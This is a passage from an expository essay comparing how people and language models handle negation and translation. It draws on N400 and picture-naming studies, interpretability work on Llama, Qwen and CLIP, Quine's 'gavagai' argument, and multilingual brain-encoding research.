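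But hardly anyone has a reason to say that a robin is not a tree. *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) tested whether the problem was the sentences rather than the negation. Nieuwland and Kuperberg asked 30 students to rate sentences for truth and naturalness, and used the ratings to select 120 sets with natural denials and 120 with unnatural ones. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" is natural to say because people might think otherwise. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is equally true, but pointless. On average, the students rated true denials 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness in the natural sets and 1.93 in the unnatural sets.

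Another group of students then read the sentences while the researchers recorded their brain activity. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words whether or not the sentence was negated, so readers must have taken the negation into account within about 400 milliseconds. In the unnatural negated sentences, true and false words both produced a large N400. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", people expect something informative, such as "comfortable". They don't rule out that people sometimes process negation in two stages.

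Later results are mixed. Haase and colleagues used more closely related alternatives than "bird" and "tree", as in "George Clooney is not a singer". For negated sentences, they found a trend in the same direction as Fischler and colleagues' result, but it wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that readers neither apply the negation fully at once nor delay it fully. *Informative Use of Negation* reports that in a task where people guessed the meanings of made-up words, the N400 was insensitive to "not" even when the negation was useful.

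### Do readers first imagine what the sentence denies?

The N400 shows when a word is hard to process, but not what a reader has in mind. *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates* (Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan, 2006) used pictures to investigate this. It proposes that someone who reads "The door was not open" first represents an open door, then rejects that representation and represents a closed door instead.

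In their experiment, 112 students in Berlin read German sentences of this kind. After each sentence they saw a picture, such as one of an open or closed door, and named the object as fast as they could. Half saw the picture after 750 milliseconds and half after 1,500. If a reader has a closed door in mind, naming a picture of one should be faster.

At a delay of 750 milliseconds, students named the matching picture faster after affirmative sentences, but neither picture had an advantage after negated ones. At 1,500 milliseconds, they were faster after negated sentences when the picture showed the real situation. Readers therefore seem to imagine the closed door late, but the experiment doesn't directly show that they imagine an open door first. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with sentences such as "The elephant is not above the giraffe", gives better evidence that readers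 start with the situation being denied. When the picture appeared immediately, people responded faster if it showed the arrangement that the sentence denied.

More recent studies challenge the idea that this first step is necessary. *Looks at what isn't there* tracked where people looked on a blank screen as they processed negated sentences in Croatian, their first language, and in English, their second. Looks corresponding to the denied situation never outnumbered those corresponding to the real one. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* describes the timing as vigorously debated.

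One possible compromise is that whether readers first imagine the denied situation depends on how many alternatives there are. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* describes a "fusion" model in which readers go straight from "not open" to "closed", because a door has only two states. A dress that is not red could be any other colour, so readers who don't know which may have to imagine a red dress first. Alternatively, the denied situation may come to mind because people usually deny what someone expected, not because negation requires it.

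People may not end up with the opposite meaning either. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) state their finding in their title, *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) explain in *“Not” in the brain and behavior* that people in this study first interpreted a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then moved towards the opposite meaning without quite reaching it. That makes sense for an adjective like "hot", since something that is not hot needn't be cold.

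### How often do models get negation wrong?

Early language models often ignored negation. In 2020, Ettinger found that BERT was largely insensitive to it, and Kassner and Schütze argued that training on plain text doesn't teach models enough about negation.

Some newer models still make many mistakes. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on 648 pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the other has "not" instead of "indeed". They compared each model's scores for two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog", and counted the model as correct if the right word scored higher.

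All figures in the table are percentages. "Sensitivity" is how often changing "indeed" to "not" raised the score of "dog" relative to "frog", even if "frog" still scored higher. The last column shows the best result after an intervention described below.

| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not" after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
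| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The error rate was 42% to 55% with "not", compared with 4% to 8% without it. Yet "not" almost always shifted the models' scores in the right direction. Suppose "frog" scores 5 and "dog" scores 1 in the affirmative prompt, while "frog" scores 3 and "dog" scores 2.5 in the negated one. The gap shrinks from 4 to 0.5, but the model still answers "frog".

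The test probably exaggerates the problem. Most animals aren't amphibians, so a model that understood the prompt perfectly would have to spread its probability over "dog", "cat", "horse" and many other words. It could rate "cat" highest and still fail because "frog" came slightly ahead of "dog". When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several correct and several incorrect words, accuracy on prompts with "not" improved greatly.

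Error rates also depend on the task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models three statements, one of which was relevant, and asked whether a claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. Qwen3-8B was wrong about 1% of the time, and Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, about 11%. On more natural sentences from an existing dataset, their error rates were 20% and 45%. Neither study tested the much larger systems now in use, which may make far fewer mistakes.

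### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how a model could register "not" and still answer "frog". They also compared two ways it might reach the right answer. It could start with all animals and lower the scores of amphibians, which they call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" and use that to raise the scores of suitable animals, which they call construction. Adding up the words that go with "not" and those that go with "amphibian" wouldn't work, because "not" by itself doesn't favour any animal.

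They examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in detail and found four steps.

1. *Attention carries "not" to the negated word.* From the activation at the end of "amphibian", a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly by layer 4 whether the word was negated.
2. *Attention in the middle layers carries the combined information to the end of the prompt.* In Llama, the key layers are around layer 14. When the researchers stopped attention there from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy with "not" dropped sharply.
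3. *The information that arrives promotes alternatives and suppresses the original.* The researchers converted the output of these attention layers directly into scores for words. For "not a gas", the top words included "solid", and for "not in Asia", "America". For a prompt that excluded Europe, words such as "Europeans" got some of the lowest scores.
4. *Later layers turn the negated meaning into an answer.* Components that process each token separately raise the scores of specific words, such as "metal" and "silver" for something that is not a gas.

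Zhou and colleagues found signs of construction in more than 80% of the prompts and signs of suppression in more than 30%, so they conclude that construction matters more. But these figures show how often another language model identified at least one relevant word, not how much each process affected the answer. That model was given the top ten words from each of nine layers, and a few of those 90 words might seem relevant by chance. The evidence for the last step is weaker, since the researchers checked about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features for eight.

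The wrong answers come partly from a competing process. In Llama, attention around layer 17 promotes "frog" because frogs go with amphibians, whether or not the prompt contains "not". Zhou and colleagues call this a shortcut. To test it, they restricted attention at the end of the prompt from a chosen layer onwards, so that it could use only the current token and an uninformative token at the start. Every model improved, as the last column of the table shows. But about a third of the answers were still wrong even with the best choice of layer for each model, so the shortcut doesn't explain all the errors.

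### Comparing a denial with a claim

Finding an animal that isn't an amphibian requires only one negation. Judging whether two statements contradict each other requires a reader to compare them, and either may be negative. Doan and colleagues propose that models do this by checking whether the statements describe the same event and whether they agree about it having happened.

Let a be 1 if the first statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negative, and let c be the same for the claim. Let m be 1 if they describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The answer then depends on

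r = m × a × c

where 1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown.

| Statement | Claim | m | a | c | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | The dog bit the man. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| The dog did not bite the man. | The dog bit the man. | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | False |
| The dog did not bite the man. | The dog did not bite the man. | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | True |
| The dog did not bite the man. | The dog bit the cat. | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Unknown |

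Doan and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini use these quantities by swapping parts of the models' activations between prompts. For each quantity, they searched for 64 directions in activation space that seemed to carry it. They then ran the model on one prompt, replaced its values along those directions with values from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. For example, if the first prompt matches the first row of the table and the other prompt matches the second row, replacing the agreement (a × c) should change the answer from "true" to "false".

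A swap like this could work for the wrong reason, for instance if the directions carried only whether the first statement was negative. The researchers therefore also used prompts in which both statements had changed from affirmative to negative. This leaves the agreement unchanged, so the answer should stay the same. Even in the least successful of these checks, swapping the agreement worked more than 99% of the time in both models. Swapping whether the events matched worked 88% and 91% of the time at the end of the claim.

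Doan and colleagues also changed the match and the agreement together. They started from a prompt with unrelated events, for which the answer is "unknown", and replaced its match with that of one prompt and its agreement with that of another. Qwen3-8B then gave the predicted "true" or "false" in at least 92% of cases, but almost never did when they changed only one of the two. Phi-4 Mini was less consistent, giving the predicted "false" in 63% of cases and the predicted "true" in 92%.

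These interventions meet Harding's criterion of use, but they leave some doubt about what the directions represent. Swapping in the *same* value preserved the model's answer less than 14% of the time when the agreement came from a prompt whose events didn't match. The directions may carry a decision between "true" and "false" rather than a general notion of agreement.

The wording mattered little as long as the events matched. The researchers found the directions using only "did not", but the directions worked at least 98% of the time with other forms, such as "never" and even "failed to", which contains no negative word. A reader needs this kind of invariance to wording.

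The formula covers only simple sentences. Given "No one visited the museum", it would treat "John visited the museum" as a different event and output "unknown", although the claim about John must be false. It also does not represent scope. For the committee's decision, *a* would have to be −1 on the first reading and 1 on the second, and the model would need to represent the reason separately.

### When the information is there but hardly counts

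Models that match images with text get negation wrong in another way. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that people use to search for pictures. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a text. CLIP scores how well the picture and text match by multiplying each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adding up the results.

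CLIP detects objects well, but it ranks pictures almost identically for "a dog" and "no dog". Across many kinds of object, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.94. For texts such as "no dog", it scored a picture without the object above one with it only 11% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The text embedding contains the negation. Suppose the embedding of "no dog" is (0.9, 0.3), where the first number represents the dog and the second its absence. The embedding of a picture with a dog is (1, −0.5), and that of a picture without one is (0.2, 0.5).

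| Text embedding | Score of picture with dog | Score of picture without dog |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33 |
| (0.9, 1.5) | 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.18 + 0.75 = 0.93 |

With the original embedding, the picture with the dog wins because the number for the dog dominates the total. Making the second number five times larger reverses the order. Alshehri and colleagues did something similar with CLIP's real embeddings, separating the part of each embedding that came from the object's name and strengthening the rest. This raised the rate of correct rankings for negated queries from 12% to about 66%. Further training helped much less. Five versions of CLIP trained to improve their handling of negation or word order scored between 9% and 19%.

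The remedy, strengthening the remaining part of the embedding, failed for "neither an umbrella nor a person" because that part favoured pictures that contained the objects.

Wrong judgements that look alike to the user can therefore have different causes. In Llama, a process that uses the negation competes with one that ignores it. For "no dog", CLIP's embedding contains the negation, but the scoring step gives it too little weight. For "neither", the signal points the wrong way.

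### Are the human and model accounts alike?

Some proposals about people resemble the findings about models. If people go straight from "not open" to "closed", that is like construction, where Llama gets from "not a gas" to "solid". If they instead reject the image of an open door, that is more like suppression. *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation* uses brain rhythms to argue that negation involves inhibition in people.

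The stages resemble each other mostly in how researchers describe them. Inhibition in the brain is a process among neurons, which the study inferred from electrical rhythms, while suppression in Llama means that an attention layer lowers the scores of certain words. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Zuanazzi and colleagues as evidence for construction in people. But Coopmans and colleagues interpret the same study as showing that people begin with the affirmative meaning, which is closer to Kaup's proposal.

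The order of the stages also differs. In Kaup's account, a reader first represents the denied situation and then moves away from it. In Llama, the negated meaning reaches the end of the prompt around layer 14, and the shortcut that favours "frog" moves the model towards the denied meaning around layer 17. However, there is no good reason to assume that layers correspond to moments in reading, since the human delays in these experiments began after the sentence had ended, and all of a model's layers run before it produces its next word.

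The N400 results are a closer parallel to the shortcut. In both, a strong association between two words has its usual effect despite the "not" between them. But the N400 is only one signal during reading, and a person who shows it can still go on to judge the sentence correctly.

A better comparison would vary the context. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that people apply negation more readily when there is a reason for the denial, and the prompts about amphibians give none. Researchers could give a model both the scuba-diving and the bulletproof-vest sentences and measure how strongly it constructs the negated meaning in each. If the natural sentences helped the model as they help people, that would be evidence of a similar process, though the model might simply have seen more sentences like them in training.

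### Testing whether an NLA preserves negation

A natural language autoencoder could in principle show whether a model represents a "not". But the edits to explanations described so far mostly replaced one object or topic with another, such as "trademark" with "copyright". A test of negation would need minimal pairs that differ only in the negation or its scope, along with controls.

| First passage | Second passage | What the explanations should show |
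|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | The dog did not bite the man. | A bite only in the first |
| The dog did not bite the man. | It is not the case that the dog bit the man. | The same denial in both |
| The dog did not bite the man. | The man did not bite the dog. | Who did not bite whom |
| The dog not only barked but bit the man. | The dog barked but did not bite the man. | A bite only in the first, although both contain "not" |
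| Because of its price, the committee did not approve the drug. | The committee approved the drug, but not because of its price. | Approval only in the second |

The fourth pair guards against a verbalizer that just reports a denial whenever the word "not" appears. The ambiguous sentence about the committee should come later in the test, after a context that settles its meaning.

The controls for comparing explanations with human summaries apply here too, such as giving both passages the same final sentence and using a probe to check that the activation still carries the negation. The test itself could have four steps:

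1. Ask the model itself what happened in each passage.
2. Give the explanations to people who haven't seen the passages, and ask them whether the dog bit the man. They can answer yes, no or can't tell.
3. Count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Explanations that always mention a bite would be right about half of the individual passages in the first row but would get no pairs right.
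4. Change "did not bite" to "bit" in an explanation, steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, and ask whether the man needs a bandage.

The last step is needed because falsifying a single claim may barely change the reconstruction score. The swaps by Doan and colleagues provide a benchmark. If swapping activations changes the model's answer but steering with the edited explanation doesn't, the model uses the negation but the NLA doesn't capture it.

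Prompts like the one about amphibians need to be scored separately. An NLA for Llama-3.1-8B would typically read an activation around layer 21, after the model has constructed the negated meaning and applied the shortcut. An accurate explanation might therefore include the claims that the text asks for an animal that is *not* an amphibian and that the next word will probably be "frog". A judge who checked only whether the explanation fits the text would mark the second claim as a mistake, even though it correctly predicts the model's wrong answer.

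## Does meaning survive translation in people and in models?

Adding a single negating word can reverse a claim, while a translation replaces nearly every word and is supposed to leave the claim unchanged. The German sentence "Der Hund biss den Mann" translates easily into English as "The dog bit the man", but the two languages are closely related, and in both a speaker can report a bite without indicating how they know about it. In Turkish, the verb form normally gives some indication of how the speaker knows.

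| Turkish sentence | What happened | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Köpek adamı ısırdı. | The dog bit the man | Saw it, or treats it as an established fact |
| Köpek adamı ısırmış. | The dog bit the man | Heard about it, or inferred it, perhaps from a bandage |

Linguists call the ending "-mış" an evidential, a marker of where the speaker's information comes from. The ending "-dı" is a little broader than "I saw it", because Turkish speakers also use it for undisputed facts, such as the year a historical figure was born. Anyone who translates "The dog bit the man" into Turkish therefore has to add information that the English sentence doesn't contain. Someone translating from Turkish into English can drop the information or write "apparently", which draws more attention to it than a verb ending does.

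These sentences have the same meaning if meaning covers only what happened, but not if it includes everything a listener learns. All three describe the same event, and a reader of any of them would say that the man needs a bandage. If the speaker had only heard about the bite, "ısırdı" would be misleading, though it's less clear that it would be false.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought translation has a deeper problem than distinctions that only one language marks. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so "gavagai" could mean "rabbit part" instead.

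Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point first at the ear and then at the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to show that "gavagai" means the whole animal if the linguist translates one expression in the question as "the same as". But a rival linguist could translate that expression as "part of the same animal as", and then the "yes" would also fit if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

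Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals that fit everything speakers are disposed to say but give incompatible translations. He claimed that there is no fact about which manual is right. Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond their evidence, so translation faces no problem that physics doesn't. Quine answered that the choice between manuals would remain unsettled even if we knew every physical fact.

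In 1975, the philosopher Gareth Evans gave a more specific reply, based on how words combine. Suppose a brown rabbit with one white foot runs past, and the speakers reject "white gavagai".

| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of "white" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | white | Reject |
| rabbit part | white | Accept |
| rabbit part | part of a white animal | Reject |

The manual in the middle row makes the wrong prediction. The manual in the last row gets it right, but it needs similar repairs for "large", "hungry" and many other words, and another translation of "white" for when people are talking about snow. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words they already know. By that standard, "rabbit" is the better translation because it lets us explain their understanding by one general ability instead of a long list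 of special rules.

A defender of Quine can reply that the simpler translation manual is only more convenient for the linguist. Whether it also describes the speakers better depends on what happens inside them, and Quine's linguist could observe only their behaviour. Someone who infers a model's internal states from its agreement with people has the same problem, because even perfect agreement would fit more than one account of what those states are about.

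Researchers can change a model's internal states, which the linguist could not do with the speakers. If changing one internal state for "white" changed the model's answers about rabbits, snow and houses in the same way, that would be evidence of one general ability. Quine would probably still deny that this settles what the state means, but the result would rule out manuals that fit the model's answers but misdescribe how it produces them.

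### How closely do everyday words match?

Quine's rival translation manuals all fit the same behaviour, but in practice speakers of different languages also use corresponding words differently. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) measured these differences for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages from 10 families. It used static word embeddings calculated from each language's Wikipedia, which represent words used in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers.

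To compare a word with its translation, such as the English "beautiful" with the French "beau", the researchers found the word's closest neighbours in its own language and translated those too. They then checked whether the two words had the same pattern of similarities to their respective neighbours.

| Neighbour of "beautiful" | Similarity in English | French translation | Similarity to "beau" |
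|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

The alignment score is the average of two correlations, one between the two columns of similarities and one from repeating the procedure starting from the other language. For these three neighbours alone, the correlation between the columns is about 0.16.

Across languages, the scores were highest for numbers, units of time and close relatives, at 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" 0.12. Even when Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53. Much of the gap between the cross-language scores and a perfect match therefore has causes other than translation.

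It is still unclear whether words for concrete things match better across languages than abstract words, as would be expected if words simply labelled categories that everyone perceives. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and how well words align. They suggest that numbers and family terms align well because each belongs to a tightly organised system, where the difference between "five" and "ten" is nearly the same in every language that counts in tens. However, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), which used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and essays by learners of English, reports that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones.

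A word can also have a high average alignment score when two languages differ clearly in how they divide its meaning. "Aunt" is among the best-aligned words, although Turkish has separate words for a father's sister ("hala") and a mother's sister ("teyze"). And a low score doesn't mean that translators get a word wrong. The alignment scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations were in meaning, and at 0.29 for Japanese and English.

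Languages whose speakers have more similar cultures aligned better, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and shared history. Culture, geography and shared history together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of the rose, which has romantic associations in some languages and not in others. Two people could agree that a sentence about a rose and its translation describe the same event, yet associate the rose with different things.

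### Predicting brain activity in a new language

Word embeddings describe texts, so they show how people use words and not what happens when someone understands them. In *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) looked at brain activity instead, testing whether an encoding model fitted to speakers of some languages could predict the responses of speakers of another.

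The first part of the study used existing fMRI recordings of people listening to a short passage in their native language, across 12 languages. The researchers took activations from 20 multilingual models, fitted the weights using every language but one, and predicted the responses of people listening to the remaining language. The predictions were better than chance, even when that language belonged to a different family.

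In the second, harder part of the study, de Varda and colleagues scanned speakers of nine more languages and predicted their brain responses using weights fitted to earlier recordings. Some of those weights came from English speakers who had read sentences, while the new participants listened to passages. The predictions were still better than chance. Word length and word frequency didn't explain the results, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. Predictions carried over best with language models whose activations were similar for a sentence and its translations. The researchers conclude that the component shared across languages is mainly meaning.

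*Nature Neuroscience* published the study in November 2026. A detailed assessment of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) finds the results compelling overall but raises several concerns. It quotes a correlation of 0.35 for the language network in the left hemisphere, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in the signal. The correlation for the matching areas on the right was 0.34.

The researchers located each person's language areas with a test in English, which all the participants spoke. The reviewer worries that this could favour areas that respond similarly to both languages. Even with a different test, the similarities between, say, Korean and Hindi speakers might partly reflect their shared knowledge of English.

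The dataset was also small. The researchers excluded people whose responses didn't correlate positively with those of others who heard the same language, and the reviewer estimated, with some uncertainty, that this removed about two thirds of the original data. These comments are about the preprint, and the published version may have addressed some of them.

Averaging is a more important limitation for the question of who bit whom. For each language, the researchers combined the activity of the whole left-hemisphere network and all participants into one average signal over time. Predicting that signal in a new language shows that something in the content affects the network in a similar way, but one number per moment can't show that speakers of two languages represent the dog as the biter in the same way. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026), MIT's announcement of the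 paper, goes much further, stating that language models interpret language much as the brain does.

### Does the language model supply the similarity?

Multilingual models learn from many languages at once, so they may represent them all in one space whether or not brains do. An encoding model fitted in one language can work in another only if the language model represents both languages similarly and brains respond to both similarly. Successful transfer is evidence that both conditions hold, but a failure doesn't show which one is unmet.

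In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on different languages. The models still developed similar spaces, especially in their middle layers. Among English, Chinese and French speakers, weights fitted to listeners of one language also predicted the brain activity of people who heard the same story in another. A model trained only on Chinese can't get its organisation from English text, so the similarity between models must come from something else, such as similar training methods or the fact that people write about the same world.

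How well a model predicts brain activity still depends on the model's training data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French for over an hour and a half. They compared LLaMA-2, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2, a model of the same size and design whose training text was about 55% Chinese. The table gives each model's prediction score as a proportion of the noise ceiling and includes a multilingual model for comparison.

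| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R Large | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 does best with English listeners, and Baichuan2 does equally well with Chinese listeners. Guo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found an advantage for English because they used models trained mostly on English. Their summary describes Baichuan2 as worst with English, but the model scores lower with French. Grammar alone does not easily explain this, because on their measure French is slightly closer to Chinese than English is.

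Guo and colleagues also report that predictions get worse as the grammar of the listener's language differs more from that of the model's main language, whereas de Varda and colleagues found no evidence that similar grammar helped. Guo and colleagues treat their result as a hypothesis because they studied only three languages. Each language group was also scanned at a different institution, so some of the differences between languages could be due to differences between scanners.

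Bilingual people allow a cleaner comparison because the same brain processes both languages. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises an fMRI study of people who read stories in English and Chinese. Their representations of meaning were largely shared, but each language changed the finer details. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* describes a similar pattern in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The relationships among concepts stayed similar across the two languages, although the researchers didn't find individual cells that matched a word with its translation. Similarly, rotating a network's hidden layer preserves the distances between its representations.

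### Shared features and separate languages

In a model, researchers can test whether the model uses what its activations share across languages, as well as whether those activations are similar. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which internal features contributed to the answer.

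Much of the process was the same in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and combined with largeness to produce "big", "grand" or "大". The researchers then changed the parts separately:

- When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with a word for "cold" in the language of the prompt.
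- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, it gave a word similar to "small".
- When they replaced the features for the language, it gave the original answer in a different language.

These results are good evidence that the model uses information about size separately from information about language, as Harding's criterion of use requires. But they come from a few simple prompts, and the features belong to a substitute model, as in the Dallas experiment. Knowing that "small" and "petit" share an opposite is also much easier than preserving a relation between two participants, or the difference between "ısırdı" and "ısırmış".

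Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the early and late layers contained more features specific to one language. Wu and colleagues proposed a general version of this pattern in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, named after a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the different senses. They proposed that a model converts different kinds of input, including several languages, computer code and images, into one shared space and later converts the result into the required output. They found that interventions with English text could change the output for other kinds of input, so the model does use the shared space.

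### Is the shared space English?

A shared space might be independent of any language, or it might be based on English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2 on tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. They applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to activations from earlier layers. When Llama 2 translated "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

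When a model translates French into Chinese, the English word readable in its middle layers may come from the method used to read them, rather than from an intermediate translation into English. Suppose a middle-layer activation contains 1.0 for the concept of a flower and nothing about language, and the model's final step adds 0.2 to the score of every English word because English was so common in training. Applying that step to the activation would then score "flower" above the French and Chinese words for it.

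| Activation | Score for "flower" | Score for "fleur" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Concept and a French signal of 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In the first row, the method produces "flower" even though the activation contains nothing specifically English. Wendler and colleagues also preferred the cautious interpretation that the middle layers work with concepts, and that this concept space is closer to English than to other languages. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that Haiku outputs English by default and relies more on features that specify the language when it outputs other languages.

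Interventions can distinguish these possibilities better than reading out words. The table compares what we would expect when a model translates French into Chinese.

| Intervention or test | If the shared space is neutral | If the model goes through English |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the concept with its average across several languages | The translation stays correct | The translation gets worse |
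| Remove what distinguishes English text from other text in the middle layers | Little changes | The translation fails |
| Use a distinction that both languages make and English doesn't | The distinction can survive | The distinction tends to disappear |

Dumas and colleagues ran a version of the first test in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They took activations for the same concept from prompts in several languages, averaged them, and put the average into a new translation prompt. The translations improved. This is hard to explain if the model needs the English word as an intermediate step, since averaging should blur anything specific to English. They could also change the concept without changing the output language, or change the language without changing the concept.

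Schut and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They pushed models towards a topic by adding a direction to their activations. Directions calculated from English text worked better than directions from the language the model was reading and writing. The space may be shared, but models may have learned its English part most precisely because their training data contained more English than any other language. Directions calculated there would then contain less noise, which would explain both results. If so, a model trained mostly on Chinese should respond best to directions from Chinese text.

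The last test in the table is the closest to the Turkish problem. French and Turkish both have a familiar and a polite word for "you" ("tu" and "vous", "sen" and "siz"). A system that converted French into ordinary English before producing Turkish would have only "you" to go on, so it would have to guess. If the model regularly produced the right form in sentences with no other clues to politeness, its middle layers must be carrying information that the English word leaves out. A wrong form would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned too little Turkish.

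### English prompts with Russian answers

Most of these experiments started with a question the researchers had chosen, but in one case a natural language autoencoder revealed a problem nobody had thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language when the user had written only in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on one of these conversations, in which a distressed user mentioned vodka. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to account for this inference, because "Russian" appeared in the explanations at a point in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

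They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer well before the model began to answer in it. Other foreign languages hardly came up, so the verbalizer wasn't inserting languages at random.

Because these references came so early, often before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the answers untranslated, the model would have learned to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found exactly this kind of training data.

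This is one of the stronger results for NLAs because the explanations led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. It would be stronger with a comparison to conversations in which the model answered in English. If the explanations often mentioned Russian in those too, those mentions would be a poor guide to what the model was about to do. Training a model without the faulty data would show whether the data caused the switching.

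The case also fits the separation between language and content that Lindsey and colleagues found. The model could apparently process an English request and represent "Russian" as the language for its answer. A person reading the same message might notice an unusual phrase and wonder where the writer came from, but would normally still reply in English. So even if the model understood the request correctly, it differed from a human reader in what it inferred about the writer.

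### What English explanations may hide

The verbalizer normally writes in English, whatever the language of the text, because it first learned from English summaries. On a multilingual exam, one explanation for Opus 4.6 referred to "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions". Both languages are widely spoken in Nigeria, but they belong to different language families. The explanation was right about the region but left the language uncertain, which resembles the mistakes in other explanations about names and places.

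An explanation in English is not evidence that the activation is in any sense English, for the same reason that "flower" wasn't decisive in Llama 2. The verbalizer in effect translates the activation, and the reconstruction score tests the translation. In the earlier experiment with false summaries, two verbalizers for the same model reached nearly the same score but gave very different accounts of the same kind of text. They were a little like Quine's rival manuals, except that anyone could check these accounts against the text and find that one was far less accurate.

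The Turkish sentences show what a translation into English could lose. An explanation that mentions a dog biting a man fits both "ısırdı" and "ısırmış". English can express the difference with "reportedly" or "according to a witness", but the verbalizer may omit such words if they barely improve the reconstruction. The same goes for the politeness of "siz" or the side of the family that a "teyze" belongs to. A researcher who read only the explanations might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent these distinctions.

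None of the NLA studies described so far tests this directly. Researchers could adapt the test for negation by asking the model in Turkish whether the speaker saw the bite, then asking people who have read only the explanations the same question. If the model can tell the two sentences apart and the people can't, the information was lost somewhere between the model's reading and the English explanation. A probe could again show whether the activation contained it.

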